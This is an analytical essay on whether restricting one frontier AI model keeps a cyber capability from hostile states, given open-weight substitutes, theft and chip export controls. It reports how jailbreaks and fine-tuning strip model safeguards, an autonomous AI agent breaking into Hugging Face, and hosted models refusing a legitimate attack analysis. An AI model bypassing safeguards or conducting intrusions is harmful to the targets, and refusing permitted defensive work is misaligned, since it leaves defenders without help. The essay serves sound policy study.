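# Does restricting one AI model deny a state the capability? Substitutes by development, theft and foreign release

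## What it means to restrict a model, and the comparison that matters

A restriction on an artificial intelligence (AI) model is any measure that limits who can use it. Developers restrict models by keeping them private or giving access only to chosen users, and governments do so by requiring export licences. Restrictions are usually meant to keep a dangerous capability from people who would do harm with it, above all hostile states. But a hostile state may be able to get the same capability by training its own model, stealing one, or downloading one that a foreign developer has published. The effect of a restriction depends heavily on how soon the state could succeed by one of these routes.

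Most large programs contain mistakes that could let an intruder in, and an AI model that reads code well can find them far faster than people can. An intelligence service that wants to break into foreign networks would ask such a model for much the same thing as a hospital that wants to secure the systems holding its patient records, or volunteers who want to repair a widely used piece of free software before anyone attacks it.

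One such model is Claude Mythos Preview, which the US developer Anthropic announced in April 2026 and said it did not plan to make generally available. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic instead gave it to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to roughly 40 other organisations responsible for critical software, for defensive work under the name Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first participants had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. A hospital outside the programme had to do without the model, as did a hostile state, though the state might have had something as good from elsewhere.

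### Weights, hosted models and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, so controlling the model means controlling the files that store its weights.

With a hosted model, the provider keeps those files on its own servers. Users send requests and get answers back, and the provider can monitor the requests, refuse some of them, or cut users off. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights, run them and modify them, and the developer can no longer see what people do with them. Mistral AI, for example, published a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls, according to the *Background* chapter of the July 2024 report on open weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out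 in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The irreversibility cost of a release is the lasting loss expected from being unable to undo it.

Someone who is free to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites Kimi K3, a very large Chinese open-weight model whose developer recommends running it on at least 64 specialised AI chips. A state can assemble that many, but a small hospital probably has to wait for a smaller version or rent access from somebody else.

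Safeguards are measures meant to prevent a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. The provider controls the safeguards on a hosted model, although users sometimes get around them with cleverly worded requests. On an open-weight model, a determined user can remove them by training the model further or deleting the filtering code. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to do this, so even a removable safeguard stops some people.

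Safeguards also block people they were not meant to stop. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. Commey recounts that the staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on machines they controlled.

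### What each form of restriction can and cannot stop

Withholding is the tightest restriction. No one outside the developer can download the model, query it, or train a copy on its answers (distillation). But withholding doesn't stop a rival developer from building an equally capable model, and its protection against theft depends on the developer's security. Bengio and colleagues report that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, though they knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Withholding also prevents all outside defenders from using the model.

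Vetted access limits a model to named users who meet certain conditions, and the provider can end any user's access. Anthropic required each of the roughly 150 organisations it added to Project Glasswing in June to meet security requirements. An insider, or an intruder in an admitted organisation's network, could still pass the access on. Excluded organisations also get only some of the benefit. When participants repair shared open-source code, everyone who installs the update benefits, but no participant is checking the software that only an excluded hospital runs.

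A developer can also open a hosted model to everyone and rely on safeguards, which restrict what people can do with the model more than who can use it. *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos. The provider still holds the weights and can withdraw the service. A foreign agency that buys access through an intermediary looks like any other customer until its behaviour reveals what it is.

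An export licence is a government's permission to supply a model, or access to it, to foreigners. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) describes a control of this kind, a June 2026 order by which the US government effectively barred non-US nationals from two Anthropic models. Such controls bind companies under the issuing government's law and, through them, law-abiding foreign customers such as hospitals. They do not bind developers in other countries, and they cannot recall weights that are already public.

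NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, another chapter of the 2024 report, lists further variants, including a ban on publishing certain weights and a staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step while watching for problems. Each of these measures applies to a particular model, the restricted model, and not to the capability itself, which several models may have at once.

### The three groups a restriction affects

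Commey divides the people affected by a release decision into three groups. This division helps identify who would look for one of those other models, because the groups respond very differently to a restriction.

Sophisticated adversaries have the means to pursue a substitute if they lose access to a model or never get it. States are the main case, although a rich criminal organisation can also have the means. Opportunistic misusers would do harm with a model that was easily available, but they will not build or steal one, or go to much trouble to find one. Restriction works best on them because inconvenience is often enough to stop them. Defenders use the model to find and repair weaknesses or to respond to attacks. They range from Microsoft to a single unpaid maintainer, and the poorer ones may have no more chance of getting a substitute than the opportunists do.

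The boundary between the two harmful groups depends on the size of the model. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and retrain that the risk of malicious use is concentrated among well-resourced actors. If so, releasing the weights of a very large model helps fewer opportunists than the word "open" suggests, at least until someone produces a smaller version or offers the original as a cheap service.

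### Danger and the benefit of restricting

The counterfactual effect of a restriction is the difference between what happens under it and what would have happened without it. As an invented example, suppose that a hostile state would do 100 units of damage in a year with the flaw-finding model and 20 with only its older tools. The capability then adds 80 units of damage, whichever model supplies it. The table shows the year's damage in four situations, and the bottom line gives the difference between the rows.

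| | State has no substitute | State has an adequate substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases the model | 100 | 100 |
| Developer restricts the model | 20 | 100 |
| Damage that restriction prevents | 80 | 0 |

The model is equally dangerous in both columns, but restricting it prevents 80 units of damage in the left-hand column and none in the right. An official who learns that the model could add 80 units of damage and concludes that restricting it will prevent all 80 has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the left-hand column applies. It would also be a mistake to read the zero in the right-hand column as proof that the model is harmless.

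Most real cases fall between the columns. If the state starts the year without a substitute and obtains one after six months, and damage accrues evenly, restriction prevents 40 units of damage. If there is a one-in-four chance that the state already has a substitute in January, and otherwise it gets none all year, restriction prevents an expected 60 units. The effect of restriction depends on what substitute the state can get, when it can get it, and whether it is good enough for the task. Testing the restricted model alone cannot answer these questions.

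The table also leaves out two of the three groups, opportunists and defenders, who may have no substitute even when the state does. Denying opportunists the capability is a reason to restrict the model in the right-hand column too, but the risk of also denying it to defenders is a reason against restriction.

### Where the idea comes from

This question predates current models. In February 2019 the US developer OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated the model and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) discussed the debate that followed and called the students' point counterfactual possession, meaning that the attacker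 acquires the knowledge even if the researcher does not publish it. The more likely this is, the less difference publication makes. They asked the same question about defenders, who might also have acquired the knowledge on their own.

Their account implies that publication most helps actors in a middle range of ability, who can apply the knowledge but not discover it. A leading state may be above that range. Shevlane and Dafoe took into account that attackers might discover the knowledge themselves or share it with each other, but argued that researchers should disregard the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same result. Instead, they said, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

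*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns the comparison into a procedure for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. The analyst names the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not completed every step.

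Kapoor and colleagues used the automated discovery of software flaws as one of their worked examples. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk low because attackers already had automated tools for this, and the team knew of no evidence that anyone had successfully used an open model to find flaws for malicious purposes. The models of 2026 have made that judgment out of date, but one of its assumptions, that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, has held up better. A restriction would make that assumption false if it shut out most defenders while a state obtained the capability by other means.

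Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the answer. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a comparison with the world before modern AI from a comparison with the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. For the same model, the right-hand column of the table shows a marginal risk of 80 against the first baseline and zero against the second. The second is closer to what a decision about restriction needs, but it leaves out substitutes that will arrive later.

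The July 2024 NTIA report brought the comparison into US policy. It counted a risk as marginal only if the risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, if it exceeded the risk from other technology, and if future releases would add to what published weights already allowed. NTIA warned against taking this test to mean that the existence of other unsafe systems makes it wise to distribute one more.

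NTIA observed that if other countries able to build such models, now or in future, do not also restrict them, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". That is hard to dispute as a claim about the eventual outcome, but it is a weaker argument against restricting a model now, since a restriction still delays access by a year if a foreign model appears a year later. NTIA also worried that restrictions might drive investment and talent to more permissive countries and strengthen adversaries. This is a more serious objection, because the restriction itself would then make the substitute arrive sooner.

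### Adding up the effects

Comparing restriction with release across all three groups requires a common measure. Economists usually use welfare, which is total benefits minus total harms, added up over time. The benefits of release include repairs that defenders make to flaws, and also benefits not directly linked to security, such as research, competition between suppliers, and privacy for a hospital that doesn't have to send its records to anyone else's servers. The harms include attacks by states and by opportunists. Commey gives effects less weight the later they occur, and subtracts a one-time amount when a release cannot be undone.

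This account is broader than those in the earlier work. Shevlane and Dafoe considered only effects on security. Kapoor and colleagues said their procedure was not a complete guide to release decisions, because it could not weigh benefits against risks and did not count what society loses when a developer keeps a model closed.

Welfare here means society's welfare, and a developer's financial interests can favor a different choice. Commey notes that a company earns subscription revenue from controlled access whether or not the control delays any adversary, and that it doesn't bear the losses from break-ins that excluded defenders might have prevented. It may therefore restrict more than is good for everyone else. A company that gains market share by giving its weights away, while others suffer the harm from misuse, is tempted to restrict too little.

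## What counts as an adequate substitute

The example of the hostile state depended on whether the state had an adequate substitute for the flaw-finding model. The example stipulated the answer, but officials considering a real restriction have to work it out. An adequate substitute is another source that lets a given actor do a given task about as well as the restricted model would, within the period that matters. Officials therefore need to specify the actor, the task and the period before they can judge whether a model qualifies.

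Commey uses a definition of this kind, counting a substitute from the moment a particular actor can first use it for a specified capability. An intelligence service that plans to study a rival's power-grid software over the next two years can wait six months for a foreign model. If the service wants to read a ministry's email before a summit in March, the same model would arrive too late to help.

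"About as well" also leaves room for judgement. In Commey's model, access is all or nothing, but many real substitutes are partial. In the earlier example, the state did 100 units of damage with the restricted model and 20 without it. If a weaker foreign model let it do 80, restriction would still prevent 20 units.

### One model, several tasks

The Chinese developer Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws identified in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. For almost anyone who can run it, GLM-5.3 looks like an adequate substitute for Mythos 5 in finding flaws.

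The next step in an attack is to write an exploit, code that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner did not intend. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of this skill, against 78.0% for Mythos 5. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that, among the models Z.ai tested, only two US models scored higher than GLM-5.3. In a separate six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Whether half the output is adequate depends on how many exploits the state needs. An agency that uses five good exploits a year may hardly notice the difference, but one preparing to attack hundreds of targets on the same day would.

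A long intrusion is harder still, because the attacker has to keep track of stolen passwords, several machines and a series of setbacks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes tests of Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, at three levels. The model did well on self-contained technical tasks. It was also the first open-weight model Irregular had tested to complete any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. In open-ended research into real software, it made progress but produced no verified result. Irregular attributes the remaining gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models more to unreliability over long operations than to a lack of security knowledge.

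Repairing software flaws involves work that no model does alone. Commey points out that a patch protects people only after somebody has validated it and users have installed it. A hospital that downloads a model as good as Mythos at finding flaws still has to test each fix and schedule a time to take its systems offline.

How capable a substitute must be depends partly on the skill of the people using it. Uren, in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, judges that open-weight models already speed up the work of expert attackers, although none can run a whole campaign on command. A state with experienced operators can therefore make do with a model that would be inadequate for a gang without any. Against easy targets, such a model may be enough even for the gang. Uren describes a hacker of doubtful skill who used two commercial models to break into at least 14 companies.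 Better models had overtaken both by the time Uren wrote, and Uren thinks the hacker could now do the same with an open-weight model running on their own machine.

### Foreign availability in US export law

US export law has long contained a substitute test. Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations lets the Commerce Department find that an item the US controls for national security reasons has "foreign availability". For this finding, an item of comparable quality must be available in fact to the country concerned from a source outside the US, in quantities sufficient to make the US control ineffective. The department then normally lifts the control or grants the licence, although the President can keep the control on national security grounds.

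To judge comparable quality, officials look at function, technical approach, performance, maintainability and anything else relevant to the purpose of the control. This works fairly well for a machine tool, whose precision is a single measurable number. A model's quality varies by task, as GLM-5.3 shows, so an official who relied on an overall score could accept an inadequate substitute or reject an adequate one. The reference to purpose is the most useful part of the list. If the US restricts a model because it writes exploits, officials should compare how well the foreign model writes exploits and disregard its skill at mathematics.

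An item is available in fact if the country makes it or can get it from another country. Published weights easily meet this test, at least for a state with the chips to run them. A model that a Chinese developer has shared only with its own government also meets it in principle, but US officials may have no evidence that the model exists. The test fits theft badly, because a stolen copy of an American model is hard to describe as an item from a foreign source, even though it would serve a hostile state as well as a foreign model would.

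For goods, "sufficient quantity" has a clear meaning. A foreign factory that makes ten machine tools a year does not replace an American supplier of thousands. But a country needs to obtain only one copy of an AI model's weights, because they are easy to copy, and its use of the model is then limited by computing power. At 64 chips per installation, a state with 6,400 spare chips could run about 100 installations of Kimi K3. For an AI model, it would therefore be sensible to read "quantity" as the amount of work the state can do with the chips it has.

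The larger difficulty is that the three conditions describe what a country can get now, so it is unclear whether a model expected in five months meets them. A four-month review could also be out of date by the time it ended.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is more flexible. Before controlling an emerging technology, the government must consider its development in foreign countries, the effect of controls on its development in the US, and how effective controls would be in limiting its spread abroad. The first factor lets officials consider foreign models that are still in training. The last is close to the restriction's counterfactual effect. The Act also declares that unilateral controls are generally less effective when an item is widely available from foreign sources.

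But these are factors to weigh, and none sets a threshold that would oblige the government to leave a technology uncontrolled. They are written for technologies, which makes them awkward to apply to one model among several with similar abilities. None covers the effect on defenders, at home or in allied countries, who would lose access.

### A substitute test for safeguard bypasses

Anthropic has drafted a narrower test that is easier to apply. It concerns jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to ignore its safeguards. In early July, Mitchell reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (2026) that the company had published the draft when it made Claude Fable 5 available again worldwide.

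Anthropic proposes to grade each jailbreak from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors first score capability gain, which is how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what is possible with tools already available, such as scanners and other public models. If the gain is zero, the jailbreak gets a 0 overall. Otherwise, they also score how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it.

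Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before any other tool could would have been serious. A jailbreak that lets a model find it today scores zero, because every scanner detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the available substitutes have changed. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to Fable 5, trying to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find while allowing many of the rest.

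This is a good test of whether a jailbreak matters, but its baseline is what the public can get. A state may have better tools of its own, so even a jailbreak with a high score may give it nothing new. The test can also understate the help to amateurs. Anthropic's measure of capability gain gives most weight to results that are useful to experts, so a jailbreak that lets a novice do what experts can already do may score low, even though it creates new attackers. Assessors may raise a score they think is too low, but they may not reduce one.

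### How far behind the substitutes are

Open-weight models are the easiest substitutes to measure because anyone can download and test them. Researchers usually express the gap between an open-weight model and closed models as a lag, which is the time between its release and the release of the first closed model that performed as well.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports results for two Chinese models. The first tests were 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web attacks and cryptography. They ranged from tasks a data analyst might solve to eight that would normally need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was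 five months behind.

AISI then had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step path to the final target, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not among the best even then. AISI summarised the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no defenders trying to remove the intruder.

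The open-weight models cost less to run than the Opus models. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro 28 cents on the narrow tasks that both always solved, so the substitute is arguably the better product for that kind of work.

AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 in cyber ability (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It rated the model's overall ability equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is six months older.

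The two institutes also worked together to test Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model. For each of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the ExploitBench test gives a model a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch for the flaw, and the model has to build the most powerful exploit it can. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a score of 32%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models.

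Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most capable models did so in six and seven. If one in ten is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the better models. A state can buy that many attempts, but it cannot count on a real target to ignore nine failures, and the simulated network imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. Repetition can therefore make a weaker model adequate for searching code on the state's own computers, but it helps much less in a live intrusion.

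Other researchers have produced broader estimates. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a general index of ability, and found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a longer lag on the group's separate cyber index, where GLM-5.3 in October matched the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Lyptus Research used 291 hacking tasks to measure how long a person would need for the tasks that models can complete, and The Decoder reports that it estimated the lag at 5.7 months.

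*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent figure for the lag, using a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

| Source | What the tests cover | Open-weight model | Lag |
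|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | Average of the best since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
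| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. A general index is a poor guide to a particular dangerous skill, and no fixed correction would make it a good one, because it can understate or overstate a model's lag in that skill. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on Raschka's index at its release but did badly at exploits. The Decoder suggests that it may have learned from the answers of US models whose safeguards hold back offensive work. GLM-5.2, by contrast, had a shorter lag in cyber ability than overall.

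The length of the lag also depends on which dates are used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted at the time that Moonshot, the model's developer, first offered it as a hosted model on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. Raschka measured a lag of 64 days when the weights came out. Using the hosted release date instead would make it 52. The figure of 93 days includes the month that had passed since the weights came out, and it will keep growing daily until a better open-weight model appears.

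Raschka also compares open-weight models only with publicly available closed models, and warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That is reasonable for tracking the market, but a government deciding whether to restrict a model needs to compare the substitutes with that model, which the public may never have used. The joint evaluation of Kimi K3 came closer to this because the institutes tested the US models with the outer layer of safeguards switched off, and so measured what the models could do for someone who had them without those safeguards.

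Officials should also trust private tests more than public ones, because a developer can train a model, intentionally or not, on material resembling a public test. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written and kept private.

Finally, the best closed models improve unevenly. AISI saw one of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its 4-to-7-month estimate compares GLM-5.2 with models from before that jump, and AISI warns that it does not predict how soon open-weight models will make the same jump. Epoch AI's longer estimate in October might mean that open-weight models are taking longer to do so, but the difference could also come from the two organisations using different tests.

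### From release to effective use

Even a perfect measure of the lag between releases would not show how long a particular state needs to obtain a substitute. A state with a strong AI industry might have a model before its developer publishes it, and a state that steals one does not have to wait for a release. Once a state has a model, it also needs chips, operators and connections to other tools to use it effectively. Commey keeps these quantities separate and lists the time that sophisticated adversaries need to get a substitute among those nobody has measured.

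Preparations a state can make at the same time take as long as the slowest of them, while the times for steps that must follow one another add up. Suppose an open-weight equivalent is released 120 days after the restricted model, and a state downloads it that day. The state needs 30 days to assemble the chips and 50 to train operators, and does both at once. Connecting the model to its hacking tools then takes another 40 days, so the state is ready on day 210. If the state's own national developer had handed over the model 60 days before releasing it on the same date, the state would have been ready on day 150.

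The restricted model would also have taken time to set up. If its developer had released it without warning on day 0, and the state had needed the same 90 days to prepare, the state would have been ready on day 90. Restriction then delays the state that waits for publication by 120 days. But a sensible state would use those 120 days to buy chips and practise on older models. It could then be ready as soon as the substitute appeared, and restriction would have delayed it by only 30 days. This is a reason to treat the measured lag as a rough upper limit on the delay, at least for a well-prepared state that can run whatever model is released.

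### When an older equivalent is enough

A substitute that matches the best models of six months ago may be all a state needs, depending on whether its targets have since repaired the flaws those models can find. Suppose a web browser has 100 flaws, of which a six-month-old model can find 60 and the restricted model can find those and 30 more. If the browser's maker has already used the older model and repaired all 60, a state with an equivalent of that model will find nothing in the repaired browser, while a state with the restricted model would find 30 flaws. But an intruder may need only one flaw, so the older equivalent could still be enough against a hospital that has not installed the update, where all 60 remain.

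Defenders who use newer models to repair their systems can make an older substitute inadequate without restricting anything, but only once the repairs reach the people who need them. Fixes to open-source software often appear in the public code before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that, for six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 had turned fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks. The attacks cost roughly $1,000 each and needed one click from the victim. An attacker who reads the fix does not have to discover the flaw, so a model months behind the best can be good enough if it produces a working attack before the update arrives.

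## Development, theft and foreign release as routes to a substitute

A state denied access to a restricted model can get a substitute through development, theft or foreign release, and it needs only one of these routes to work. Governments can slow some routes much more easily than others, so how long a restriction delays a state depends on which routes that state has and how fast each one is.

### Adding up the routes

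Commey gives each route a substitution rate, λ, which is the chance per unit of time that a state still without a substitute obtains one by that route. If the rate stays constant, the average wait is 1/λ, so a rate of 0.5 per year means an average of two years. If the routes are independent, meaning that progress on one doesn't change the chances on the others, the total rate is the sum of their rates.

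The rates of independent routes add. If a route has a constant rate λ per year, the chance that it has not produced a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. A state is still waiting only if every route has failed so far, and the chance of several independent failures is the product of their separate chances. For two routes with rates of 0.4 and 0.1, multiplying e^(−0.4t) by e^(−0.1t) gives e^(−0.5t), the same as for a single route with a rate of 0.5.

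Take an invented state with rates per year of 0.4 for development, 0.1 for theft and 0.8 for foreign release.

| Routes open to the state | Combined rate per year | Average wait | Chance of a substitute within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.3 | 9 months | 73% |
| All but theft | 1.2 | 10 months | 70% |
| All but development | 0.9 | 13 months | 59% |
| All but foreign release | 0.5 | 2 years | 39% |

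Stopping all theft lengthens the average wait for a substitute by about three weeks, while ending foreign releases lengthens it by 15 months. But the value of closing one route depends on which others are open. If foreign releases had already ended, stopping theft would add six months, extending the wait from 2 years to 2.5. Security spending is therefore much more worthwhile once good models are no longer free to download.

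A rate of 0.8 per year for foreign release gives a 55% chance of success within a year, not 80%, because the rate applies only while the state is still waiting. The one-year chances for development and theft are 33% and 10%. The chance that at least one of the three routes succeeds within a year is 73%. Adding the three percentages would give 98%, because the sum double-counts cases in which more than one route succeeds.

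The rates also differ greatly between states. China has some of the world's best AI developers, so a model like Kimi K3 counts as domestic development for China but as a foreign release for Russia, Iran or North Korea. A state with hardly any AI industry might have a development rate of 0.05 instead of 0.4. With the other two rates unchanged, its average wait would be just over a year, but without foreign releases it would be almost seven years. Measures that barely affect China can therefore matter a great deal for other hostile states.

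Nobody has measured the rates at which adversaries obtain a substitute through development, theft or foreign release. For illustration, Commey assumes a combined rate of 0.95 per year for sophisticated adversaries, which means an average wait of about 1.05 years.

### When the simple sum misleads

A constant rate implies that a state that has waited eleven months is no closer to a substitute than when it started. That may be roughly right for theft, where an opening can appear at any time, but it is wrong for a training run that takes six months or a foreign developer that has announced a release date. Suppose the invented state knows that a foreign model will come out in exactly 15 months, the average wait implied by a rate of 0.8. With development and theft as before, its average wait for a substitute rises from 9 months to 11, because the foreign model can no longer come out early.

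The routes may also not be independent. Commey notes that the model rules out common shocks, events that speed up or slow down several routes at once. A new way to train models on fewer chips, for example, would help both the hostile state's own developers and the foreign developers whose models it hopes to download. Suppose there is an even chance that such a method appears. If it does, development has a rate of 0.6 and foreign release 1.2, and if it doesn't, they have rates of 0.2 and 0.4. The average rates are still 0.4 and 0.8, but the average wait rises from 9.2 months to 11.7. If the two rates varied independently, it would be 10.6. An official who added the average rates would underestimate the average delay and be too confident about how long any one delay would last.

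States also respond to being denied a capability. Commey extends the model to let each actor choose how much effort to put into getting a substitute, and actors that value a substitute more get one at a higher rate. An estimate of that rate based on an ordinary AI model may therefore be too low for one that is far better than anything else available.

### Building a model under chip controls

To train its own model, a state needs specialised chips, data, and engineers who know how to run a very large training job. Export controls act mainly on the chips, which, unlike an engineer's knowledge, are physical objects that customs officers can stop.

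The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, has been tightening the rules on China's access to advanced chips since October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it has done so "in fits and starts". In January 2026, BIS loosened the rules with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), under which officials consider certain chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming they should be refused. According to Commey, the change covers chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced ones.

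A Chinese developer could use chips outside China. It could put its own chips in a subsidiary's data centre abroad, but US rules have required a licence for that since November 2023, as BIS reminded exporters in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It could also rent someone else's chips in a third country and send its training job over the internet. Controls on shipping chips to Chinese companies did not clearly cover renting, because the developer never receives the chips.

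A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it, according to BIS (2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement also applies if the data centre's owner starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will divert them. Many US-owned customers are exempt from this second requirement.

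"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 counts for a little under 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. That is far too few to train a rival to the best US models in a reasonable time. But if Kimi K3's recommended 64-chip installation can use H200s, 760 of them could run eleven copies of that model. The remote-access rule therefore slows the training of new models much more than it limits the use of finished ones. The rule counts data centres that share work across a network as one, which makes it harder to split a large training job into several small rentals.

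Enforcement is a separate problem. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that on 23 November the Commerce Department restricted trade with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying US computing power to Chinese customers, and with six other Southeast Asian entities. The department acted only after a months-long delay and a public scandal.

The November rule also removed the export category for AI model weights. The Biden administration had created this category in January 2025 as part of a worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the scheme. The US now tries to slow foreign development mostly by controlling chips and their use.

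### How large the computing gap could become

Rhodium Group estimated how these choices might affect the computing gap, the ratio of total AI computing power installed in the US to the total available to Chinese firms, at home or by remote access. In the first scenario, the US government makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent US computing power through large American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces strict limits on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. In both scenarios, the gap in 2030 depends on how fast China can expand its own chip production.

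| | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal on remote access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement makes a large difference in 2027, when the gap would otherwise be sixfold. By 2030, Chinese production matters at least as much as US policy. The gap is then fivefold under either strict enforcement with strong Chinese production or a deal with weak production. Rhodium Group thinks a muddle between the two scenarios is most likely, because the US administration fears Chinese retaliation and the balance of influence within it keeps shifting.

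The gap between the US and China in computing power is much larger than the gap in what their models can do. If the computing power available to Chinese firms doubled every year, they would need 2.8 years to make up a sevenfold difference, yet the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. This is partly because the US total includes many chips that serve customers, and a developer needs only a fraction of a country's chips to train one model. Reaching a result also takes less computing power once someone else has worked out how. Doubling the computing gap would therefore probably not double a state's wait for a substitute, although it would limit how many copies the state could run.

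### Copying from a hosted model

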